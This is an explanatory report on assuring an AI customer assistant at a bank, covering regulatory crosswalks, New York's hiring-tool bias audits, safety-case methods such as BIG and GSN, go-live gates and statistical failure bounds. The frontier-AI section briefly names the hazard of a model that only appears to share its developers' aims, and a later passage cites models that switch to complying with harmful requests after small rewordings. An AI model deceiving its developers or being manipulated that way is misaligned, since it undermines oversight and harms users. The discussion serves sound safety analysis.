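The rules also differ on who can do the assessment. Under the AI Act, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can assess themselves. An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate needs a certification body, and the American guidance allows validators from inside or outside the bank if they are competent and independent enough to challenge the model's builders. Hiring the most independent assessor for everything wouldn't satisfy all three, because an ISO auditor examines how a bank approves its models and doesn't measure how often the credit model is wrong.

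Facts such as which supplier hosts the assistant can still be reused for every rule, and so can a test result if the system, version and conditions match. An assessor's verdict is the hardest to reuse because the assessor reached it by applying one particular rule.

### What New York's bias audits found

Even a complete crosswalk can't show that a system is safe, because the rules may require the wrong measurement. The Federal Reserve accepts that serious risk can remain after rigorous validation and that an accurate model can be dangerous if a bank misuses it. The best evidence on how far a required audit can fall short comes from hiring.

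New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates or decide promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

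The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get an *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb (the four-fifths rule) and may investigate if the ratio is lower. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

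In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer judges whether any of these conditions applies. Two companies could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a published ratio could help somebody sue them for discrimination.

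The audits that did appear were often thin. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. A quarter of the reports either used test data instead of records of real applicants or left the data source unclear. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show how the tool treats people.

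Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. In the example above, suppose the tool also processed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 40 out of 150, or about 27%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool selected all 50 instead, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

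On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might actually have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Firms in Europe that want to fill such gaps must also consider data-protection law, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias.

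Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so many employers published unflattering numbers. But one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How an average can hide bias

An audit can also miss bias even when its data are complete and genuine, because Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from several employers and kinds of job. In Gerchick and colleagues' collection, 62% of the audits did not make clear which jobs they covered.

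Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The tool selects 50 white applicants for each type of job, 60 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 35 Black applicants for finance jobs. In finance, the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white selection rate is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, which is low enough to prompt questions. When both types of job are combined, the tool selects 47.5% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, giving a ratio of 0.95, which would probably not raise concern.

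In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One company, pymetrics, had screened them all using online games. Overall, its algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by the company's own researchers had likewise found no cause for concern.

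The researchers then looked at each position separately, which is how American employment law judges discrimination. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to explain by chance. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The company had tried to remove bias from every model it built, and an outside study it funded had confirmed this for the seven models examined.

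The data cover 2018 to 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect, so the study tests the averaging, not the city's audits. Only about 40% of applicants gave their race. A ratio below 0.8 is also a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. Even so, the finding is hard to dismiss because the same decisions look acceptable or worrying depending on how an auditor groups them.

The employer may be liable for the error. In Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, says that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". But vendors may also be liable. Dunham reports that a federal judge has ruled that Workday, which supplies screening software, can count as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law.

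A bank's overall test score has the same weakness as a pooled ratio. If 20 of the 500 weekly questions were about debt, the assistant could get all 20 wrong and still score 96%.

### Who checks the audits?

New York's enforcement was too weak to catch many of these faults. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

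The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department's review was superficial, since two competent reviewers would probably disagree about only a few of the audits. According to the Comptroller, the department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The law also gave them few criteria for checking the audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether an auditor should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

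The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Employers can expect closer inspection, which should expose missing or faulty audits. But pooling data from several jobs into one ratio is legal, so better enforcement won't reveal the results for each job.

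Local Law 144 is unusually loose, so its record can't show that all audits are worthless. Requiring audits to report results for each job separately, use data from real applicants and state how much data was missing would have addressed much of the criticism. A deployer can ask for those details even when the law doesn't require them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that a certification body examined how an organisation manages AI, within a stated scope, and found that this met the standard. The auditors check, for example, that the organisation assesses risks, gives people responsibility for them and corrects its mistakes. They may look at test records to see whether staff followed the procedure, but they don't certify that a given model is accurate, safe or fair, or that a customer could cope without the model.

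An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not establish compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies have drafted a separate quality-management standard for that purpose, prEN 18286. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft of 30 October 2025, which turns the Act's article on quality management into controls that a provider can implement and an auditor can inspect. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard and cites it in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a provider that presumption.

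The certificate still has some value to a deployer. A provider with working procedures is more likely to record faults and tell its customers about them, and a bank can't inspect every supplier's procedures itself. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises customers to obtain a provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that matter to their own use. It also advises them to track whether the provider has fixed critical findings and to confirm that the fixes address the risks in their own systems.

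The bank should therefore check the certificate's scope before relying on it, since it may cover the provider's research division and not the service that hosts the assistant. The bank should also keep testing the assistant, because the certificate can stay valid even if the provider replaces its language model a week after the audit.

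## How can a single argument connect the four functions?

A crosswalk shows which evidence bears on which duty, but a bank could fill in every row and still not know whether its assistant should be answering customers. Someone has to explain how the test results, contracts and rehearsal records together justify letting the assistant answer them. An assurance case sets out this explanation so that others can look for its weak points. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the first safety cases to 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957.

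### The parts of an assurance case

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) builds a small safety case for an infusion pump, a machine that gives patients measured doses of insulin. It starts with the *claim* that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The *context* defines the claim's terms. A design document identifies the pump, a user's guide describes routine use, and "adequately safe" means the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British standard, a company may stop reducing a risk only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

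The *strategy* is how the engineers propose to support the claim. They go through their list of hazards one by one, which gives them three *sub-claims*, about blood sugar falling too low, blood sugar rising too high, and infection. They split each sub-claim further until they reach statements that a test result or document can support directly. Those results and documents are the *evidence*.

| Part | Infusion pump | A doubt about it |
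|---|---|---|
| Claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use | Patients have come to harm while using the pump correctly |
| Context | The design document describes the pump | The factory may build something slightly different |
| Strategy | Deal with each hazard separately | An infection can raise blood sugar, so two hazards may interact |
| Sub-claims | The risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection are under control | Earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which the list omits |
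| Evidence | Test results for the pump's doses | The tests may have used older software |

The doubts about the design document and the missing hazard come from Hawkins. A doubt can be about the conclusion or the reasoning. Harm to patients who used the pump correctly would be a *rebuttal*, evidence that the claim is false. If the tests had been run on older software, that would *undercut* the argument, because the pump might still be safe but the tests would no longer be evidence of that.

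Hawkins asks engineers to look for doubts each time they split a claim, and offers several ways to respond. They can show that a doubt is mistaken, for example by using tests to prove that users can't tamper with the pump. They can change the system or the argument, for example by adding allergic reactions as a new hazard with its own sub-claim. If they doubt a document, they can add a separate *confidence argument* about who wrote and checked it. Some doubts, such as whether people follow the user's guide, will remain until the pump is in use. For these, the engineers specify which training records, audits and hazard reports the operator must collect.

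Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. The most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. It puts claims (called goals) in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

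Engineers can also divide a large GSN argument into modules, and one module can rely on a claim that another supports. This would suit an organisation with four assurance teams, since each could maintain its own module and still see how the others depend on it. But drawing the diagram doesn't check the argument, because an arrow from a false claim to a bad test looks the same as any other.

### The modules of the BIG argument

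The BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues at York published in March 2025, is a template for the safety case of any AI system. BIG stands for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded. Users are meant to balance safety against other ethical aims, integrate technical evidence with evidence about people and organisations, and ground the result in the established practice of industries such as aviation. The template has four main modules, each supporting the ones above it.

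| Module | Question | Method behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Could anyone affected reasonably object to the system's use? | PRAISE |
| System safety | Is the whole system safe in its surroundings? | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | Does a model trained for one job meet the safety requirements that the system places on it? | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | Could the model's abilities lead to unacceptable outcomes? | A framework for advanced AI, adapted |

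Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) set out PRAISE in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. An organisation that uses it records who benefits from the system, who bears the remaining risks, and whose control over their own lives the system limits. It then has to argue that the overall distribution is fair to every group.

At this point the organisation must justify its trade-offs. It removes unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears risk and gets nothing in return. In Porter and colleagues' example of a self-driving taxi service, pedestrians might face a new danger from taxis they never use. The organisation also checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. Specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, then discuss the remaining trade-offs. They move back and forth between intuitions, ethical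 principles and practical facts until everyone can accept the result, a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

The bank's equivalent of the pedestrian might be a customer in debt, who bears the risk of bad advice while the bank saves money on staff. The bank might have to send all questions about debt to a person before it could call the arrangement fair.

PRAISE provides no formula for reaching agreement. Porter and colleagues concede that researchers still lack settled ways to measure non-financial benefits or limits on autonomy. Their taxi service is also imaginary. They worry that powerful parties could dominate the discussion, and recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist. However, one ethicist may have little power to prevent this if the company pays them.

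Porter and colleagues give transparency a supporting role in PRAISE, rather than making it a core principle, because its value depends on its use. A warning that bad weather will soon force a taxi to stop helps a remote operator take over, but other disclosures might distract people or help an attacker. Transparency covers records of human decisions, such as why developers chose a dataset, and explanations of the system's outputs. Porter and colleagues judge both by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give the right amount of information.

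In BIG, explainability is therefore a means to other ends. That makes sense for the taxi's operator, who needs an explanation in order to act. It fits less well where the law entitles a customer to know why a bank refused a loan, because the bank must give that explanation even if it makes nobody safer.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of the method for the system module. Engineers define the conditions in which the system should work, identify hazards, and turn each hazard into safety requirements. They also have to argue that the system stays safe when it leaves those conditions. Safeguards outside the AI may provide part of that safety. Habli and colleagues describe a drone in which a monitor prevents an AI component from sending sudden large changes to the propellers,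 so the engineers may need less evidence about the component.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides the method for models trained to do one job. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the argument.

Habli and colleagues' medical example shows how this can alter a model. The model recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in dose can harm these patients, and the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers gave the model information about dose changes and penalised large ones during training. This reduced the figure to 8%, which was still nearly three times the clinicians' rate.

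The general-purpose module covers models developed without a single use in mind, like the one behind the bank's assistant. Habli and colleagues adapted it from a framework in *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024). For each worrying ability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls keep the risk low enough. Habli and colleagues say such arguments are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny.

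The bank would probably need both model modules. The provider's evidence about the language model belongs in the general-purpose module. If the assistant looks up the bank's own documents before answering, the bank can justify that added step in the purpose-specific module.

### Following the wildfire requirements down

In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to a neural network that spots wildfires from small satellites and sends alerts to the ground. The two hazards they identified were that the emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. Habli and colleagues reuse the four resulting requirements to illustrate BIG's system module.

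| Requirement for the alert service | Requirement for the model | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Mark nothing six pixels (180 metres) or more outside the fire | Met in internal tests; one independent image of a non-urban area failed |
| Tell the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None | Left to the safety case for the whole service |
| Identify 95% of active fires in the satellite's images | Identify 95% of fires that meet a standard detection threshold | Missed at most 0.76% in simulated satellite passes |
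| Raise no more false alarms than an existing service, about 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 a month | 0, 27 or 96 in simulated passes, depending on how strictly the researchers judged unclear cases |

The argument breaks down the 200-metre requirement in the most detail. Each pixel covers 30 metres of ground, so the researchers told the developers to keep the model's error below six pixels. They then required the training labels marking each fire to be no more than six pixels outside the real one. In internal tests, the model stayed within six pixels of the labels. A reader can trace a fire crew's needs to the accuracy of the labels on individual images.

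The reader can also find a weakness in the argument. A label five pixels off the real fire would satisfy the data rule, and a model five pixels off the label would pass the test. If both errors were in the same direction, the alert would be 300 metres from the fire. This possibility is a reason to doubt the 200-metre claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

The three-hour requirement does not apply to the model because it depends on how often satellites pass overhead and how quickly they can send a message. If one of the eight satellites failed, the service might miss its deadline even if the model stayed as accurate as before. The 95% requirement applies to the model in a narrower form that excludes faint fires. Someone responsible for the whole service would have to decide whether that exclusion is acceptable.

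False alarms matter because they can draw firefighters away from real fires or teach operators to ignore alerts. The limit is about 52 false alarms a month, based on a NASA-run service that reports about 5,000 fires a month in the United States, including about 52 that don't exist. Hawkins and colleagues tested their model on simulated passes over Oregon and judged by eye whether dull blue patches in the images were fires. On the strictest reading, the model raised 96 false alarms, which they call a marginal miss. That description is generous because 96 is nearly twice the limit, Oregon is only one state, and the test didn't cover a month of operation.

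The most useful test came from another organisation, which collected images independently of the developers. In every urban image, the model reported many fires that weren't there. The original scope had included urban land, so Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the safety case should record cities as a limit on the model's use. The model had not yet flown on a satellite, so the claim was easy to correct.

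### What BIG leaves out

BIG is a safety argument and has no top-level module for continuity of service or legal duties. Its system module covers backup components and monitoring, but treats them as ways to prevent harm. Habli and colleagues suggest in their closing remarks that safety and security might come together under "resilience engineering", but do not develop the idea. Porter and colleagues deliberately leave responsibility, including its legal side, for a separate argument.

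Leaving continuity out of a wildfire service's safety argument hardly matters, because an outage means missed fires, which are already hazards. But switching off the bank's assistant would end the danger of wrong answers, so its safety argument might appear sound while thousands of customers waited for help. A bank that wants to cover all four functions has to add branches for resilience and compliance.

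### A sketch for the bank

The bank's argument could start from the claim that *the customer assistant is acceptable for answering routine questions about accounts and fees, with the contact centre as backup*. The context would specify the version of the language model, the documents it can look up, which questions count as routine, and the bank's impact tolerance. The strategy is to support one sub-claim for each function.

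| Function | Sub-claim | Main evidence | If the provider has changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wrong answers rarely cause serious harm, and staff can correct them | Tests with questions about debt, fraud and bereavement | The results describe the old model |
| Explainability | Complaints staff can find out why the assistant gave an answer and tell the customer | A trial in which staff traced past answers to the bank's documents | The new model may use the documents differently |
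| Resilience | Customers can get answers within the impact tolerance when the assistant is off | A rehearsal in which the contact centre handled every query | The evidence still holds |
| Compliance | The bank meets the rules that apply to the assistant and can prove it | The crosswalk and its records, including the rehearsal | Records of model tests no longer match the live system |

The rehearsal supports both resilience and compliance, since UK rules require financial firms to test whether they can stay within their impact tolerances, but it might not support them equally. If the contact centre had collapsed by noon, the bank would have good evidence that it ran a test, but also that customers couldn't rely on the fallback.

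The argument assumes that the live model is the one the bank tested. If the provider has replaced it, three of the four sub-claims lose their support. The resilience sub-claim still holds because contact-centre staff can answer questions without the model. If each function kept a separate file, the assumption might appear in all four or in none, and nobody would see that three sub-claims depended on it.

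The sub-claims also depend on each other. Staff can permanently correct a wrong answer only if they can trace its source. The bank will be more willing to withdraw a faulty assistant if it knows the contact centre can cope without it.

Somebody needs to try to disprove each sub-claim. For example, the assistant might look up the right document and then ignore it. Tracing the answer to the document would then give the customer a false explanation. The bank could check for this by changing a fee in a test copy of the document and seeing whether the assistant's answer changes too.

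The bank cannot calculate its confidence in the whole argument precisely without knowing how often the four sub-claims would fail together. If it is 95% sure of each one, it could be about 81% sure that all four are true, provided they are independent. But they share an assumption, so the bank can say only that the figure is between 80% and 95%. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reports little evidence that any proposed method of calculating such confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

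### The Nimrod and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review of the accident, which Haddon-Cave led, found it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of flying behind it was "safe anyway" and treated the task as paperwork.

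In the passage that Aerossurance reproduces from the official review, Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. He was criticising a bad safety case, though anyone who trusted it would have been worse off than with none. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further than this passage, saying that the review blamed the loss in large part on safety cases.

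Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, has a more general objection. As Hawkins summarises it, people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, looking for supporting evidence and ignoring the rest. They may also write the case after the engineers have finished, too late to influence the design.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied in 2020 that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. They accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias was such a big problem, civil aircraft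 certifiers didn't suffer badly from it. It's a fair question, but he offered no evidence that they weren't badly affected.

Hawkins' search for doubts at every step is meant to counter the bias. But the person who writes the argument also chooses the doubts, and may choose easy ones, so Hawkins adds an independent review. The wildfire project supports this precaution, since the developers' own tests had found no false alarms before the outside team tried the model on cities.

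*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists another criticism, that the value of a safety case depends on the regulatory culture around it. A bank that writes an assurance case voluntarily may have no regulator to challenge the case, so it would need to appoint someone to do so.

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this in the BIG paper and say that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible, not because anyone has conclusively shown that they work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that the same is true of most safety activities, which is a reasonable defence of the profession but doesn't tell a bank whether an assurance case is worth the cost. BIG's examples also come from separate projects, and none follows one live system through all the modules. For now,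 the bank would be wise to start with something as short as the sketch above and expand it only where a doubt requires more evidence.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins and colleagues make similar criticisms of the safety cases that researchers have proposed since 2024 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They see these mostly as attempts to justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have found nothing dangerous. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. A safety case that starts after training can't influence earlier development decisions and may become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety".

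They also find faults in how people build these arguments. One published sketch claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and attaches evidence directly to that claim, without explaining why the evidence should be enough.

The top claim in the paper's example, written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. The example covers two hazards: a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The example draws on published research, so it shows what a fuller argument would look like but doesn't establish that any real model is safe.

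Feakins and colleagues also answer Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a safety case should involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the objection in principle, but a developer under pressure to release a model could still write the conclusion before collecting the evidence.

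The earlier work was less naive than this criticism may suggest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that developers can't rely for long on arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because better models will eventually acquire them. BIG's general-purpose module comes from *Safety Cases*, the framework that Feakins and colleagues criticise for concentrating on deployment. Habli is an author of both York papers. A bank that uses BIG should therefore treat the general-purpose module as the least settled of the four.

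The bank didn't train the language model behind its assistant, so it can test only the finished product. If Feakins and colleagues are right, those tests alone can't support the safety claim. The bank could ask the provider which risks it considered during training and what it changed as a result. If the provider won't say, the bank can record the missing answer in its assurance case as an open doubt.

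## How is the decision to go live made from such different evidence?

The evidence in the bank's assurance case consists of a rate of harmful answers, a trial with complaints staff, a one-day rehearsal at the contact centre and a folder of legal records. Nobody can sensibly add these together, but at the go-live gate somebody has to use them all to decide whether the bank should launch the assistant, launch it with limits, or wait.

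### Averages, floors and judgement

The simplest rule is a weighted score. Each function marks the assistant from 0 to 1, the bank multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results, and the assistant goes live if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose it gets 0.95 for safety, 0.90 for explainability and 0.95 for compliance, but 0.40 for resilience, because the rehearsal showed that the contact centre could handle only 4,000 of the assistant's 10,000 daily queries. With equal weights of 0.25, the total is 0.80, so the assistant passes a threshold of 0.75.

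An average lets good paperwork make up for a missing fallback. The resilience mark could drop to 0.20 and the assistant would still pass. The result also depends on the weights. If resilience counted for 40% and the other functions for 20% each, the same assistant would score 0.72 and fail.

A floor is a minimum mark for each function. With a floor of 0.60, the assistant fails on resilience however well it scores on the other functions, and the bank knows what to fix. A floor suits the four functions better than an average, because a customer who can't reach the bank gains nothing from a well-explained model.

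With a floor of 0.60 for each function, an assistant that scored 0.61 on everything would pass, while one with three perfect marks and a 0.59 would fail. Each extra floor also makes the bank more likely to reject a good system. If each of the four functions wrongly failed good systems 10% of the time, independently of the others, the bank would reject about 34% of them. A floor of 0.60 also makes no sense for compliance, because a bank that meets 60% of its legal duties is breaking the law. The bank would do better to write its floors as plain conditions, such as "the contact centre can take over every query for a day".

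The remaining option is for a named person to read the assurance case, decide and give reasons. That person might notice that the rehearsal took place on a quiet Sunday, which no mark would show. But their judgement is hard to check. Firms and other organisations quoted in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) said that deciding when a model is ready can be subjective. They asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was needed, and whether a model had to match a human or do much better.

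A few respondents also said senior managers may hold back because they fear personal consequences. UK rules expect these managers to take "reasonable steps", but the respondents found it unclear what those steps are for AI. Managers will probably refuse too often if they would be blamed for a bad launch but not for a long delay, and approve too easily if their bonus depends on the launch date.

The bank can combine floors with judgement by applying the floors first, then asking a named person whether a system that clears them should go live. That person can refuse a system that passed every floor but needs a formal waiver to approve one that failed any of them. The bank then has little need for a weighted score, except perhaps to help choose which system to review next.

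### The Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework

Muhammad and Yow (2026), in *Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework*, combine scores and floors in a more detailed way. The two researchers, at the University of Regina in Canada, begin with a risk score between 0 and 1. An assessor estimates the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of a failure and converts them into a severity:

severity = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k controls how steeply severity rises. If k is 3, L is 0.5 and I is 0.8, the severity is about 0.70. The risk score is a weighted average of severity and five other ratings. These cover the sensitivity of the setting, the governance duties that apply, the system's technical exposure, the uncertainty of its surroundings, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Each organisation chooses its own weights.

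Two indices then measure the evidence. The traceability index is the plain average of five marks, for records of data, records of model versions, logs, control over changes, and success in reproducing results. The explainability index is a weighted average of six marks. It gives 20% each to whether explanations reflect the model's real behaviour and whether the organisation logs them, and 15% each to stability, coverage, usefulness to people and consistency between training runs.

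Muhammad and Yow add gates because a firm can have all the right documents and still be unable to reproduce a decision or explain it credibly. To pass, both indices must reach minimum values that rise with the risk score.

| Risk score | Minimum traceability | Minimum explainability | If the system meets both | If it misses either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
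| 0.70 to 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
| 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox (a closed test environment) |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |
| Below 0.30 | None | None | Research sandbox only | Research sandbox only |

They also calculate a final "assurance adequacy" score from the risk score and the lower of the two indices. Their published figures fit the square root of the two numbers multiplied together. They tried the method on five simulated cases:

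| Case | Risk | Traceability | Explainability | Final score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detector in a lab | 0.62 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.665 | Pilot or controlled rollout |
| Same detector in a security centre | 0.83 | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.770 | Deploy with controls |
| Biometric access control, weak evidence | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.48 | Block |
| Biometric access control, strong evidence | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.814 | Deploy with continuous audits |
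| Credit scoring | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.782 | Deploy with controls |

The gates give the two biometric cases opposite decisions, despite their equal risk scores, because their evidence differs. The intrusion detector has identical evidence in both settings, yet its final score is higher in the security centre because the risk there is greater. This is a flaw in the final score, since a firm that read it as a measure of readiness would rate systems as more ready in riskier settings. The decision procedure avoids this problem by ignoring the final score and comparing only the two indices with their floors.

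Small changes in an assessor's scores could reverse some of these decisions. If an assessor put the detector's risk in the security centre at 0.85 instead of 0.83, the detector would need a traceability index of 0.80 and the gate would block it. The stronger biometric system exactly meets its explainability floor, so taking 0.05 off its mark for faithful explanations would lower the index to 0.74 and block it too. Muhammad and Yow accept that weights and thresholds reflect an organisation's appetite for risk. They recommend varying them to see whether the decision changes, and leave basing them on records of real incidents to future work. Because the cases are simulated, nobody knows whether a system that the gate blocked would have caused more harm than one it let through.

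The framework also has no floor for safety or resilience. A higher risk score only increases the evidence required, so a system with the maximum score of 1 could go live if its logs and explanations were good enough, while a system with hardly any risk can never leave the research sandbox. The bank could borrow the idea of floors that rise with risk but replace the indices with its own conditions. It could also set the risk level by category. Many of the FCA's respondents wanted thresholds based on how critical a model's decisions are and how independently it acts, instead of statistical risk scores. Assessors could still disagree about a system's category, but they couldn't change it by adding 0.02 to a score.

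### What a clean test can establish

A safety condition usually needs a number, which has to come from testing. Suppose the bank defines a serious failure, such as telling a customer in debt that a missed payment has no consequences, and finds none in 3,000 test questions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean answers is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit.

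For an assistant that answers 10,000 queries a day, a serious failure rate of 0.1% means 10 serious failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the bank would need about 30,000 trials without a serious failure. Topics with few test questions are a bigger problem. If the test contained only 20 questions about debt and the assistant got them all right, the failure rate for debt could still be as high as 14%.

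These bounds hold only if the trials are independent and represent real use. The bank could write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times to reach 3,000. If the assistant treated all rewordings alike, the bank would have tested only 100 questions, and the bound would be about 3%. But rewording can sometimes change the response. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after small changes to the format. Questions written carefully by bank staff may therefore be a poor guide to how the assistant responds to customers who type hastily.

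The bound also depends on checkers recognising every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to 0.2%. A team also must not repeat the test until the system passes. A system that fails on 0.1% of questions has about a 1 in 20 chance of answering 3,000 without a failure, so a team that tried ten fresh sets would have about a 40% chance of at least one clean run.

Combining claims weakens confidence further. As with the sub-claims in the bank's assurance case, 95% confidence in each of four claims guarantees only 80% confidence that all four hold. To be 95% sure of all four, the bank could require 98.75% confidence in each. A 0.1% bound would then take about 4,400 clean trials instead of 3,000. This helps only with claims that sampling can test, which excludes whether the bank's contract lets it inspect the provider's records.

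### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed in April 2026 that regulators certify AI systems on the basis of a statistical bound. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it must hold for. Engineers can't work out what rate is acceptable from the system itself. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility.

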